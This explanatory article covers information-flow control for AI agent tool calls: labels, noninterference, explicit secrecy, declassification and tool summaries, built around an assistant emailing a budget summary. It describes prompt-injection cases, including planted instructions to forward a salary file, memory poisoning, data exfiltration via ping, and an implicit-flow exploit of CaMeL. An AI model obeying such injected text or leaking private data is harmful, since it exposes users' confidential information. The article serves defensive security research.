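# Specifying and checking what data an AI agent's tool calls expose or modify

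## What can an AI agent's tool call expose or change?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions or remote services that read a file, query a database or send an email. Each call passes data to something outside the model, and many calls change stored data. Information-flow analysis, a branch of computer security that goes back to the 1970s, tracks where data goes after a program gains access to it. For agents, this means attaching labels that record who may read the data and whether an untrustworthy source could have influenced it, then checking each tool call against the labels before it runs.

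### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs software to act on that text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, the agent loop. The software sends the model the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either a reply for the user or a request to call a tool with certain arguments, in a format the software can parse. If the software runs the call, it appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a reply for the user.

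The model requests tool calls but never executes them itself, so other software can always refuse a call before it runs. Tool results accumulate in the model's context, and the model can use any of them when it writes the arguments for a new call. For example, a salary figure that entered the context at step two can appear in an email at step nine.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to data sources. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the custom connector that each new data source used to need. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that the protocol had more than 2,500 contributors by its second anniversary in November 2026. In July 2026, its maintainers reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main development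 kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client inside the AI application requests a list of tools from a server, shows the list to the model, and forwards whichever call the model chooses. A call to a weather tool contains little more than the tool's name, `get_weather`, and one argument, the location "New York"; the result is a line of text with the temperature and cloud cover. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool definition contains a name, a prose description, a schema for the arguments, and some optional items. The schema specifies the form of a call, such as that the location must be a string. It has no standard field for who runs the weather service, whether the service keeps the locations it receives, or who can read them there. A summary, which states when a call is secure and what it does to labels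 and stored data, is meant to supply that information.

### Exposure and modification

A tool call exposes data when the data reaches a party that can read it or a place where others can read it. This can happen through the call's arguments, its recipients, or what it stores for later readers.

Data exposed through a tool call's arguments is the easiest to overlook. *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026) describes a home assistant that runs entirely on its owner's device. When the owner asks about the weather at the doctor's office, the assistant sends the office's exact coordinates to a weather company. The location has leaked before any answer comes back. The paper's tests of how common this is are preliminary and come from one prototype, but the example is enough to show how such a leak can happen.

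Parties other than the company that runs the tool may also see an argument. MCP lets a server mark a parameter for copying into the headers of the web request, where proxies and load balancers can read it, so under the specification, developers should not mark passwords or personal data. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool that can make a web request can send data out, even if the request only loads an image. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that leaked secret keys through `ping`, a command that tests whether another machine is reachable. The command looks up the machine's name before the test, and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker's server.

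An email call lists its recipients, but a call that posts to a group chat contains a channel number and doesn't list the people who will read the message. The prototype in Microsoft's *Information-flow control* therefore looks up the channel's current members before it decides whether a message may go out.

A tool call that stores data can expose it long after the call ends. If an agent saves a summary to a shared folder, anyone with access to the folder can read it from then on. The same is true of a comment on a public code repository.

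Modification is a separate matter. Costa and colleagues model a tool as a function that takes a datastore and some arguments, and returns a possibly changed datastore along with a result:

f : D × str* → D × str

The weather tool exposes the user's location without changing the user's data. Deleting a local file exposes nothing but may destroy the only copy. Sending an email both exposes and changes data, because it delivers the message to the recipient and adds a copy to the outbox.

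MCP has optional annotations that follow roughly this division. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) explained in March that `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` concern changes to the tool's environment, while `openWorldHint` concerns contact with outside parties. They mention that a client might automatically approve read-only tools from a trusted server. This sensibly guards against unwanted deletion but not exposure, because a read-only tool such as the weather tool can still expose data. The annotations are also only hints, so a malicious server can mark a tool read-only and delete files anyway. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

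A tool call that modifies data can cause other data to be exposed later. In one attack that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, an untrusted document caused ChatGPT to store malicious instructions in its long-term memory, and the application then leaked the user's later conversations.

### Ana's assistant

Ana has an assistant with three tools: `read_file`, `summarise` and `send_email`. The `summarise` tool is itself a language model, so there is no code we can read to find out which parts of its output depend on which parts of its input. Ana's folder holds two files: `budget.txt`, which Ana, Ben and Dana may read, and `salaries.txt`, which only Ana and Ben may read. Ana asks the assistant to email Dana a summary of the budget.

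The assistant should read `budget.txt`, summarise it and send the result. But if the budget has only a single line for staff costs, the model might request `salaries.txt` to fill in the detail, pass both texts to `summarise`, and send Dana a summary that mentions what Ben earns. This can happen without an attacker. Costa and colleagues note that models misread what users want and make unnecessary calls even when all the data comes from trusted sources. Microsoft gives the example of an inbox assistant that reads a colleague's preview of the quarterly sales and then drafts a reply to somebody who isn't yet allowed to know the numbers.

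The other way this leak can happen is through prompt injection, in which someone places text in the model's input so that the model will treat it as an instruction. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also relies on mixing trusted and untrusted content. Prompt injection works because a model receives one long sequence of text and can't reliably tell which parts come from its user. Researchers call it indirect prompt injection when the text is inside a web page, document or email that the agent reads while working.

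In Ana's case, a supplier might have sent figures that she pasted into `budget.txt`, including an instruction for AI assistants to forward `salaries.txt` to an outside address. Injected text can also be subtler. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies notes that leave the task unchanged but add a supposed requirement to include certain personal details, for example for an audit. Some models then include the details, at rates that differ widely between models. Ana would find this harder to notice, because Dana would still get the budget summary as planned, with some extra lines in it.

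Such theft is possible when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Ana's assistant has all three because it can read `salaries.txt`, reads the supplier's text, and can call `send_email`. A server for the code-hosting site GitHub also had all three. It could read public issues, which anybody may file, read private repositories, and publish what it found in them. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three at once. This would work, but an assistant that can't both read Ana's files and send email for her would be of little use. The advice also addresses only theft, and the accidental leak to Dana needs no untrusted content, only private data and a way to send it out.

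Microsoft suggests that, as a rule of thumb, designers should assume a model's mistake or an attacker's injection can cause anything the agent can do for its user. If so, separate defences against mistakes and attacks make little sense. A check on where the salary data is going stops both emails, regardless of what caused the tool calls.

### Why permission for each tool is not enough

A list of permissions, the obvious check, would not catch the accidental leak because it allows every call involved. The assistant may read both files because Ana may, and it may also summarise text and email Ana's colleagues.

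Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, call this permission laundering. In their opening example, which is close to Ana's, an agent summarises a salary spreadsheet and industry benchmarks from the web, then emails the summary to a distribution list. They cite ChainFuzzer, a testing tool that found 365 multi-tool vulnerabilities across 19 of 20 real agent applications. The problem can also arise within an organisation. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a database tool that handles confidential records and a planning tool with controls suited only to less sensitive material. Each tool works correctly alone, but when an agent passes the database tool's output to the planning tool, the confidential data loses the controls it requires.

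Tightening the list doesn't help much. If Ana bars the assistant from `salaries.txt`, it can't prepare a pay summary for Ben, who is entitled to one. If she bars it from emailing Dana, it can't do today's task. Christodorescu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the lack of a developer who can write down the permissions in advance. A conventional phone app has one because it does a fixed set of things, but an agent's task is unknown until the user types it. The MCP maintainers make a related point that the risk of a tool called `search_emails` depends on what else the agent can do in the same session.

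Ana could also inspect every call. The MCP specification recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling it, partly to prevent accidental leaks. She might well spot Ben's pay in the draft, but she would be more likely to miss a less direct disclosure such as "most of the increase comes from one senior hire", especially after approving forty harmless messages that day. Costa and colleagues name confirmation fatigue as a weakness of this approach.

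All of this applies to other software too. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning observed that most access controls govern immediate access to an object without accounting for where its information can go afterward. Sabelfeld and Myers made the same criticism of access control and encryption in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (2003). Dong and colleagues likewise point out that tool permissions determine whether an agent may call a tool, but not which values it may put in the arguments.

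### Labels, their ordering and the join

Denning's remedy was to attach the restriction to the data. Her model has a set of security classes, which later authors usually call labels, and a relation between them. In current notation, A ⊑ B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. An operator called the join, written ⊔, gives the label of anything computed from several inputs. If a program computes a value from a₁, …, aₙ and puts it in b, the step is secure when

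label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) ⊑ label(b)

The relation has to be transitive, meaning that if A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C. Otherwise a system could forbid copying a to c while permitting a copy from a to b and another from b to c. Denning showed that, given transitivity, a sequence of steps is secure whenever each step is. Lists of tool permissions don't guarantee this. Software can still check an agent's calls one at a time, provided it looks at the labels of the data and not just the names of the tools.

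The join must also be the *least* upper bound. It is at least as restrictive as each input's label (A ⊑ A ⊔ B and B ⊑ A ⊔ B), and no more restrictive than necessary (if A ⊑ C and B ⊑ C, then A ⊔ B ⊑ C).

For Ana's files the convenient label is the set of people who may read the data. Fewer readers means a more restrictive label, so the ordering runs opposite to the size of the set: A ⊑ B when A contains everybody in B. The join is then the intersection, because only somebody entitled to read both sources should read what comes out of them:

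{Ana, Ben, Dana} ⊔ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana, Ben, Dana} ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana, Ben}

An email is acceptable when every recipient belongs to the set. Here is the accidental leak again, with both kinds of check:

| Call | Tool permission | Permitted readers of the data | Label check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `read_file` on `budget.txt` | passes | Ana, Ben, Dana | passes |
| `read_file` on `salaries.txt` | passes | Ana, Ben | passes |
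| `summarise` on both texts | passes | Ana, Ben | passes |
| `send_email` to Dana | passes | Ana, Ben | fails |

The assistant could still send the combined summary to Ben. If it had read only the budget, all three readers would have been allowed to see the summary, and the email to Dana would have been sent.

Labels also apply to storage. Denning distinguishes storage locations with a fixed label from those whose label changes with their contents. Suppose the assistant saves the combined summary in a notes file that Dana can open. If the file's label is fixed at {Ana, Ben, Dana}, the write must fail. If the label can change, the write may proceed, but the label becomes {Ana, Ben} and Dana loses access to the file.

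A second label, integrity, tracks influence. In its simplest form it has two levels, trusted and untrusted, with trusted ⊑ untrusted, and the join of any mixture is untrusted. Costa and colleagues pair the two labels. With the supplier's figures in it, `budget.txt` carries ({Ana, Ben, Dana}, untrusted), and after the assistant has read both files its context carries ({Ana, Ben}, untrusted). One rule they consider allows consequential actions only when the label is trusted. This stops the supplier's injected line from triggering such an action, but if sending email counts as consequential, it also blocks the legitimate summary to Dana, because the model generated that call after reading the supplier's text. The rule about readers, used alone, allows that summary. It doesn't prevent injection, but an injected instruction can then send data only to people already entitled to it.

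The join can restrict a summary more than its contents require, because the label reflects everything the model had read. If the assistant opens `salaries.txt` and then writes three sentences about office rent, the label is still {Ana, Ben} and the summary still can't be sent to Dana. Costa and colleagues accept this in their basic design because they have no precise way to trace which inputs shaped a model's output.

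The join is too lenient in another respect. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examines ordinary tasks, with no attacker, in which several tool results are harmless individually but together support a sensitive conclusion about the user. Reader sets can't catch this because, by the least-upper-bound property, if Dana may read each item separately, she may also read anything computed from all of them. Whoever assigns the labels would have to restrict some of the harmless-looking items from the start.

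A tool call can also reveal information without copying it. If the assistant emails Dana only when a salary exceeds some threshold, she can learn something about the salaries from the email's arrival, even if the email is blank. Denning called this an implicit flow. Noninterference rules out implicit flows because it requires that changing secret inputs changes nothing an observer can see. Explicit secrecy, a weaker property, allows them.

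## What is promised when a call is said not to leak?

Suppose Ana's assistant has read Ben's salary and can email Dana, who isn't allowed to know it. The assistant might copy the figure into an email, which is an explicit flow. It might send an email containing just the word "approved" only if the salary exceeds a threshold, which is an implicit flow like the one in the earlier example. Or it might send the same email whatever Ben earns but take longer when the salary is high, so that Dana can learn something from when it arrives. The delay is a side channel, meaning a by-product of the computation, such as its duration, that carries information. A promise that a call "doesn't leak" could cover any or all of these.

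### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference, the strictest of the usual promises. The usual version for stored data compares two possible starting points.

Write d₁ ≈ d₂ when two datastores agree on everything Dana may read. They can differ in anything else, including Ben's salary. Give the assistant the same request in both cases, and let run(d) be the datastore when it finishes, including Dana's inbox. The assistant is noninterfering towards Dana if, for every such pair,

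d₁ ≈ d₂ implies run(d₁) ≈ run(d₂)

In a system with many users, this has to hold for each of them.

Copying the salary fails the test, because Dana's inbox would contain 90,000 after one run and 60,000 after the other. The "approved" email also fails, since one inbox has an email and the other doesn't. The delay passes if arrival times don't count as part of the inbox. If they did count, the delay would fail, but few agents could meet the definition, because language models take longer over longer texts. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and network packet length from their model.

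The definition must also cover runs that never finish. If the assistant hangs whenever Ben's salary exceeds the threshold, Dana could infer something about his salary from the lack of a reply. Strict noninterference forbids this because it requires that either both runs finish or neither does. The termination-insensitive form requires run(d₁) ≈ run(d₂) only when both runs finish, so it allows the hang. Garby, Gordon and Sands note in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that almost all security guarantees of this kind are termination-insensitive.

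A single hang leaks one bit, but the bits add up if the program keeps being restarted. Garby and colleagues found this problem in CaMeL, an agent design in which a model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels while running it. Whether a policy check stops the program can depend on a secret, and when it does stop, an ordinary retry loop outside the interpreter starts it again. Someone who can steer the retries learns one more bit each time, and eventually the whole secret.

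Comparing two runs, as the definition does, matters because software that monitors only one can miss an implicit flow. Another program that Garby and colleagues used against CaMeL works roughly like this. Two variables, `tmp` and `rich`, start out true and public. If the user's bank balance is above a threshold, the program sets `tmp` to false. If `tmp` is still true, it sets `rich` to false. Then, if `rich` is true, it emails the attacker. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that changes `rich`, so CaMeL never marks `rich` as secret and allows the email. The attacker receives an email exactly when the balance is high.

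### Explicit secrecy

Many practical tools track copies of data but ignore implicit flows, in which information leaks through a program's decisions, because these are hard to track in modern languages. *Explicit Secrecy* (Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, 2016) sets out to define what such tools guarantee.

Their definition splits a running system into a command part, which determines the next step, and a state part, which holds data. Take one actual run and write down what each step did to the state, leaving out how the system chose that step. Chained together, the steps give a function g from datastores to datastores. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if

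d₁ ≈ d₂ implies g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

This resembles noninterference, except that g always repeats the steps of the original run, even on a datastore where the system would have acted differently. If the assistant sent "approved" because Ben earns 90,000, g also sends "approved" on the datastore where he earns 60,000. Dana's inbox is the same both times, so the implicit flow goes undetected.

Explicit secrecy is weaker than noninterference in practice, but neither property implies the other. Suppose a program copies Ben's bonus into an email if the bonus is zero, and otherwise writes 0. The email always contains 0, so noninterference holds. Explicit secrecy fails because the copying step would reveal a different bonus if it ran on a different datastore. Schoepe and colleagues give an equivalent example.

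The strength of explicit secrecy depends on what counts as state and what counts as command. The condition is always met if nothing counts as state, and it becomes a form of noninterference if everything does. Schoepe and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, counting every part that directly contains secrets as state. Costa and colleagues, who adopt explicit secrecy for their agent design FIDES, count only the tools' datastore as state and treat the conversation history and latest message as part of the command.

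Suppose the model reads `salaries.txt` and then types Ben's salary into an email. The text of the email is part of the command, so g sends "90,000" on every datastore, and the run passes. Read literally, the definition catches a tool that copies the salary into an email by itself, but misses the more likely leak, in which the model copies it through its context. FIDES does track labels through the context, so the software is better than the definition here. Treating message text as data, and only the choice of tool as command, would probably be closer to the definition's intended meaning.

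| What happens | Strict noninterference | Termination-insensitive noninterference | Explicit secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tool copies the salary into an email | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| The model copies the salary from its context into an email | forbids | forbids | forbids only if message text counts as state |
| The model sends "approved" only above the threshold | forbids | forbids | allows |
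| The run hangs above the threshold | forbids | allows | allows |
| A call takes longer when the salary is high | allows | allows | allows |

### Is noninterference too restrictive for agents?

Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because they consider noninterference too restrictive. They argue that enforcing noninterference would essentially mean blocking every tool that may write public data once any tool that may read private data has run.

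This is true of the ordinary agent loop, where all tool results enter one context. As with the summary about office rent, nobody can show that the salaries didn't influence a later email to Dana.

But an agent can split its work across separate contexts. Suppose Ana asks for a pay summary for Ben and a budget summary for Dana. Before opening any file, the model could write a short program from her request alone. The program would summarise the salaries in one conversation and email the result to Ben, then summarise the budget in another and email that to Dana. Changing Ben's salary would change Ben's email but nothing Dana sees, so noninterference still holds even though the email to Dana comes after a private read.

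Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, that supports this. A program can copy a conversation, work in the copy and then discard it. Every value carries a label. They proved termination-insensitive noninterference for every program in the language, using a version of the definition that allows for random model outputs. They then tested an agent three times on each of 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. With GPT-5.2 and enforcement on, the agent succeeded in 36 of 48 attempts. CaMeL succeeded in 32 with its policy checks off and 18 with them on.

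So an agent can have a noninterference guarantee and still be useful. The sample is small, though, and the results are less direct evidence about private data because the obstacles the paper describes come mainly from untrusted data, such as a file whose instructions the agent must follow to make a payment. The agent could also mark some untrusted data as trusted. Without that option, successes fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

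The objection holds for tasks where a public action has to depend on private data, such as telling Dana whether Ben's salary is above the threshold. Separate conversations don't help with these tasks. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the correct calls or final response depend on what the tools return. This was true of 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, and about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. Only some of these tasks combine private data with a public action, so the percentages are upper limits on the share that noninterference would rule out but explicit secrecy would allow.

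If implicit flows are allowed, the assistant can send or withhold a harmless email depending on the answer to a yes-or-no question about Ben's salary, and 17 such questions are enough to find any whole-number salary below 131,072. An honest mistake is unlikely to produce such a sequence, but an injected instruction might. Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is especially unsound for malicious code, because its author can choose which flows to exploit.

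### When the tools have stronger proofs than the agent

In *Symmaries*, Khakpour and Berthier (2025) generate summaries of Java methods and prove them sound for termination-insensitive noninterference. Such proofs for all the ordinary programs among Ana's tools would rule out a tool called `notify_if_above` that reads the salary itself and emails Dana if it exceeds a threshold. But the assistant can get the same result by reading the salary and then deciding whether to call `send_email`, which delivers public text to the requested address exactly as its summary states. Proofs about individual tools therefore don't establish noninterference for the agent.

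FIDES's definition treats a whole tool call as one step, so it also forbids `notify_if_above`. An implicit flow violates the definition only if the decision happens inside a tool rather than in the model. If no tool's public effects depend on private stored data, every run satisfies the literal definition, whatever the model copies from its context. The tool proofs alone would then establish the agent's formal guarantee, even though the assistant could still type Ben's salary into an email to Dana.

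The summaries that Khakpour and Berthier generate account for what influenced the decision to make a call. In their example, a method that writes to a file, the guard covers the labels of the arguments and a label called `pc`, for "program context", which records that influence. An agent that tracks only copies has no sound value for `pc`. If it wrongly assumes that the decision was public, the tool's proof doesn't apply to the call. In the ordinary agent loop, the safe value is the label of everything in the context, which brings back the restriction that Costa and colleagues wanted to avoid.

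### Modification under untrusted influence

These definitions have counterparts for integrity. Here d₁ ≈ d₂ means that two datastores hold the same trusted data but may differ in untrusted data, such as the supplier's figures. Noninterference then requires the trusted data to match after the run as well. An assistant fails if text in `budget.txt` can make it delete one of Ana's trusted files or change the recipient of a payment.

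The integrity version of explicit secrecy is much less useful. It would stop the assistant from copying the supplier's text into a trusted file, but a prompt injection often works by changing which tool the agent calls. This is an implicit flow, which explicit secrecy does not cover. Costa and colleagues' rule for consequential actions therefore requires both the arguments and the decision to make the call to be trusted. Their confidentiality rule constrains only the arguments.

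Untrusted data should have some influence, since the budget summary should reflect the supplier's figures. *AgentSecBench* (2026) therefore defines a narrower property. The test is whether some protected feature of the response or action can change when only the untrusted text varies, while the trusted instruction and the information the agent is authorized to reveal stay fixed. For Ana, the protected feature could be the list of recipients, while the wording of the summary could vary.

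*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) applies a similar comparison while an agent is running. It replaces an untrusted source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still make the call. If the model answers no, the source probably caused the call. This answer is only the model's estimate, with a self-reported confidence score. The method also tests sources one at a time, so it could miss an instruction that appears in two documents, because replacing either copy leaves the other in place.

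### Deliberate release

Declassification is the deliberate, authorised release of data that its label would otherwise restrict. Suppose Ana decides that Dana may know the average salary. The average depends on Ben's pay, so both noninterference and explicit secrecy forbid sending it to her. Schoepe and colleagues handle this with a definition based on the set of starting datastores that an observer still considers possible. Only an authorised release may shrink that set. After releasing the average, the assistant can repeat it, because Dana learns nothing new. Adding Ben's own salary would shrink the set again without authorisation, so the definition forbids it.

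An injected instruction could still trigger an authorised release. Robust declassification addresses this by permitting a release only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple form of it in a command shell for agents. In one of its configurations, a command may send data to any internet address without the user's approval unless it has been exposed to both private and untrusted data.

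With the supplier's text in `budget.txt`, this rule would stop both the attacker's email and the accidental one to Dana. But if both files were trusted, it would let the assistant send Ben's salary to Dana by mistake. Costa and colleagues suggest treating releases in a trusted context as intentional. That is hard to reconcile with their observation that models make mistakes even when all the data is trusted. Kim and colleagues point out that users can remove the exception for trusted data to catch such mistakes, though the assistant may then ask for approval more often and complete fewer tasks.

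The integrity counterpart of declassification is endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted. For example, a model might sort an incoming email into one of n fixed categories, and the agent could then treat the category as trusted. The sender controls at most log₂ n bits this way. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsement in their language can't weaken the secrecy guarantee, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. Endorsement can weaken integrity, though, and attacks succeeded in two of their 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the task was to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement the attack fails, but the agent can't make a genuine payment from such a file either.

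## What does a summary of a tool's data behaviour say?

When Ana's assistant requests a tool call, the software checking the call can look up the tool's summary and combine it with the labels of the data involved. The software uses a summary because noninterference and explicit secrecy both compare what happens to two datastores, and nobody can run that comparison for every call. If the tool is a remote service, the software may also have no code to examine.

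### A contract in place of the code

Khakpour and Berthier define a summary as a contract with two parts. The guard gives the conditions under which a call is secure, and the effect gives the labels of the result and of stored data after the call. When Symmaries analyses a Java method that calls a second method, it requires the second method's guard to hold at the point of the call and then applies the effect to the labels, without analysing the second method's code again.

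Programmers have long used contracts like this. In SPARK, a programming language designed for formal verification, the checker assumes a subprogram's contract when it analyses the callers and verifies the contract when it analyses the body (AdaCore, *How to Write Subprogram Contracts*). Software that checks Ana's assistant analyses a caller, so it assumes the tools' summaries are correct.

A guard is more useful than a verdict of "secure" or "insecure" because the same code can be harmless in one place and leak data in another. Writing to a shared file is fine for a lunch menu but not for Ben's salary. A guard postpones the verdict until the caller supplies the labels.

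In Symmaries, the guard can refer to the labels of the arguments, the `pc` label for whatever influenced the decision to make the call, and facts about the stored objects reachable from the arguments. The effect has one assignment for the label of the returned value and one for each fact about those objects after the call. Every assigned label is an upper bound on the data's sensitivity.

### Two Java methods

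Khakpour and Berthier's examples use two labels, ⊥ for public and ⊤ for secret. The first example, `RandomAccessFile.write(r1, i0, i1)`, writes bytes from the array `r1` to a file, starting at position `i0` in the array and continuing for `i1` bytes. The open file itself is called `this`. The guard is

pc ⊔ level_i0 ⊔ level_i1 ⊔ level_r1 ⊔ level_this ⊔ objlevel_r1 ⊔ objlevel_this = ⊥

A join is ⊥ only if everything in it is ⊥, so nothing secret may reach the call. Each object has two labels here. `level_r1` covers which array `r1` refers to, and `objlevel_r1` covers what the array contains. The length `i1` matters as well as the contents, because someone who opens the file can count the bytes. The `pc` label matters because that person can also see whether the write happened.

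The effect sets the contents of the array and the file to ⊥, which the guard already required. The guard therefore treats the file as readable by anyone, so Ana's assistant couldn't use the method to save salary data even in a folder that only she can open. To allow that, the guard would need to compare the joined label with the destination's label.

The second example, `FileInputStream.read(r1)`, fills an array with bytes from a file and returns the number of bytes it read. Its guard is always true, since reading sends nothing out. The effect does the work:

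objlevel_r1 := p0 ⊔ level_this ⊔ objlevel_r1

Here `p0` is the label of the data in the file. The same method reads public and secret files, so `p0` is unknown when Symmaries analyses the method and remains a symbol until a caller supplies the label. If the file is `salaries.txt`, `p0` is secret and the array becomes secret. The join correctly keeps the array's old label, because a short file leaves some of the earlier bytes in place.

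The label of the returned count joins `pc` with the labels of the array and the open file but leaves out `p0`, so the summary has the file's data flowing into the array but not into the count. This is a little too permissive, because the count is the file's length when the file is shorter than the array. Unless the label on the open file covers the length, the summary treats the length of a secret file as public. That is probably harmless for a salary list, but if a file contains only "yes" or "no", its length reveals the answer.

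### Aliasing

The summary of `write` also covers aliasing, where two names refer to one stored object, so a change made through one name shows through the other. Suppose `shared/notes.txt` is a link to Ana's `notes.txt`. The assistant writes Ben's salary to `notes.txt`, and the software changes that file's label to {Ana, Ben}. If the software has no record of the link, `shared/notes.txt` keeps its old label of {Ana, Ben, Dana}, and the assistant can read the salary through that name and send it to Dana.

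Symmaries records aliasing as a set of true-or-false facts about pairs of references, such as whether one may lead to the same object as another. An analysis often can't determine whether two references do lead to the same object, so it has to assume that they could. A write therefore raises the label of every object that might be the one written. This is safe, but it can restrict data that the method never touched.

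Agents have the same problem with links, synchronised folders and documents that have several identifiers. It is arguably worse when two servers are involved. A document might be listed as `budget.txt` on one server and as a string of digits on the other, and separate summaries of each server's tools wouldn't show that these are the same document. Someone who knows how the storage is set up has to supply that fact.

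### Read sets and write sets

FIDES needs much of the same information about an agent's tools. Costa and colleagues use two sets for each tool f: the read set R(f), which contains the stored items that the tool may read, and the write set W(f), which contains those it may change. Let τ(x) be the current label of stored item x, ℓ_f the label of the decision to call the tool, and ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ the labels of its arguments. After the call, FIDES computes

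ℓ = ⨆{τ(x) : x ∈ R(f)} ⊔ ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

and gives ℓ to the result and to every item in W(f). These two sets replace the detailed effect in Symmaries, at the price of assuming that every input may influence every output. The design is now available to developers: Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced its release in May as part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, though Microsoft describes the feature as experimental.

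In FIDES, a separate policy serves as the guard. Costa and colleagues' rule about readers checks only the labels of the arguments, which is enough for `send_email` because the text is an argument. If a tool instead takes a file's path and emails the file, this check passes even when the path is `salaries.txt`, because the path itself is harmless. The guard for such a tool must also check the labels of the tool's read set.

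FIDES replaces the old label of each item in W(f) instead of joining it with the new one. This works if the tool overwrites the item. If the tool only adds to the item, the old contents remain, and the new label might be too permissive for them. The fix is to put the item in the read set as well, because its final value depends partly on its earlier value.

A small procedure in IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019) shows the same dependency. `Replace(S, Index)` changes one character of the string `S` to the value of a global variable, `Char`. Its contract lists `Char` as the only outside data the procedure reads, and specifies that the final value of `S` depends on `S`, `Char` and `Index`. `S` is one of its own inputs because the procedure leaves its other characters unchanged.

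In FIDES, listing an item in both sets can put an overly strict label on the tool's output. Suppose Ana's outbox contains a message to Ben about salaries, and the assistant emails the budget to Dana. If the outbox is only in the write set, its label changes to {Ana, Ben, Dana}, even though it still contains the message to Ben. If it is in both sets, the outbox correctly keeps the label {Ana, Ben}, but the confirmation that the email was sent gets the same label. Once the confirmation enters the assistant's context, the assistant can't send Dana a second email. One solution is to treat each message as a separate stored item. Another is to list the inputs of each output separately, as SPARK does. Costa and colleagues also let tools label individual fields of a result, which would allow a public confirmation.

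### Who receives the data, and what comes back

Read and write sets are hard to apply to an outside service because nobody else can see its storage. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that asks the user which private data may go to which outside party and then enforces the answers. GAAP relies on two kinds of annotation, which Stanley and colleagues call a partial specification of each service, and stores them on the user's side as JSON, a common text format for structured data.

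The first kind of annotation identifies the outside party, which could be the whole server, one tool, or a value computed from the call's arguments, such as the recipient's address for email. Without annotations for the file and email servers, GAAP would have to ask whether the user wants to share "all filesystem contents with all entities of the email server". With them, it can ask about sharing `feedback.txt` with `user@example.com`. The user's answer also applies to other tools that reach the same party, so the user gets fewer questions.

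Stanley and colleagues point out that an email may expose its text to the mail provider as well as the recipient, but their example annotation uses only the recipient's address. That suits users who trust their provider with all of their mail. Other users would need the annotation to list the provider as a second party.

The second kind of annotation describes what a service may return later. If an agent gives a food-ordering service a password and a list of dishes, a later response may well repeat the dishes but should never contain the password. GAAP logs everything it discloses to each party and, by default, treats any later response from that party as possibly containing any of that data. An annotation can mark the password argument as one the service will never return, and GAAP then stops attaching the password's label to food orders.

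In terms of read and write sets, the first call writes to the service's storage and the later call reads from it. The annotation removes one of the possible flows between them, and is best understood as a claim about copying. A reply of "wrong password" depends on the password without containing it, so the annotation would be false if the goal were noninterference.

GAAP applies the same idea to files, using the file's path as the outside party. If one task writes the user's Social Security number to a file, a task that opens the file a week later receives the contents with the Social Security number label attached.

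### Summaries for Ana's tools

Here are summaries for two of Ana's tools, assuming that her files are on her own computer and that she trusts her mail provider. "Sources" means the labels of all the arguments, joined with `pc`.

| | `read_file(path)` | `send_email(to, body)` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard | always true | every recipient is a permitted reader of the sources |
| Read set | the file at `path` | empty |
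| Write set | empty | a new message in the outbox and in each recipient's inbox |
| Effect on labels | the result gets the sources ⊔ the file's label | the messages and the confirmation get the sources |

The confirmation carries the body's label because a mail server may reject a message for its size or contents. If a check ignores implicit flows, the guard for `send_email` omits `pc`.

To compose two calls, take the guard of the first, and add the guard of the second with the labels as they stand after the first:

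guard(f, then g) = guard(f) ∧ guard(g)[labels after f]

Suppose the assistant reads a file and emails its text unchanged. Suppose also that the path, the recipient and the decision to make both calls depended only on Ana's request, which isn't secret. `read_file` has a guard that is always true and an effect that gives the text the file's label. Substituting that label into the guard for `send_email` leaves only the condition that every recipient must be a permitted reader of the file. Dana meets this condition for `budget.txt` but not for `salaries.txt`, and Ben meets it for both.

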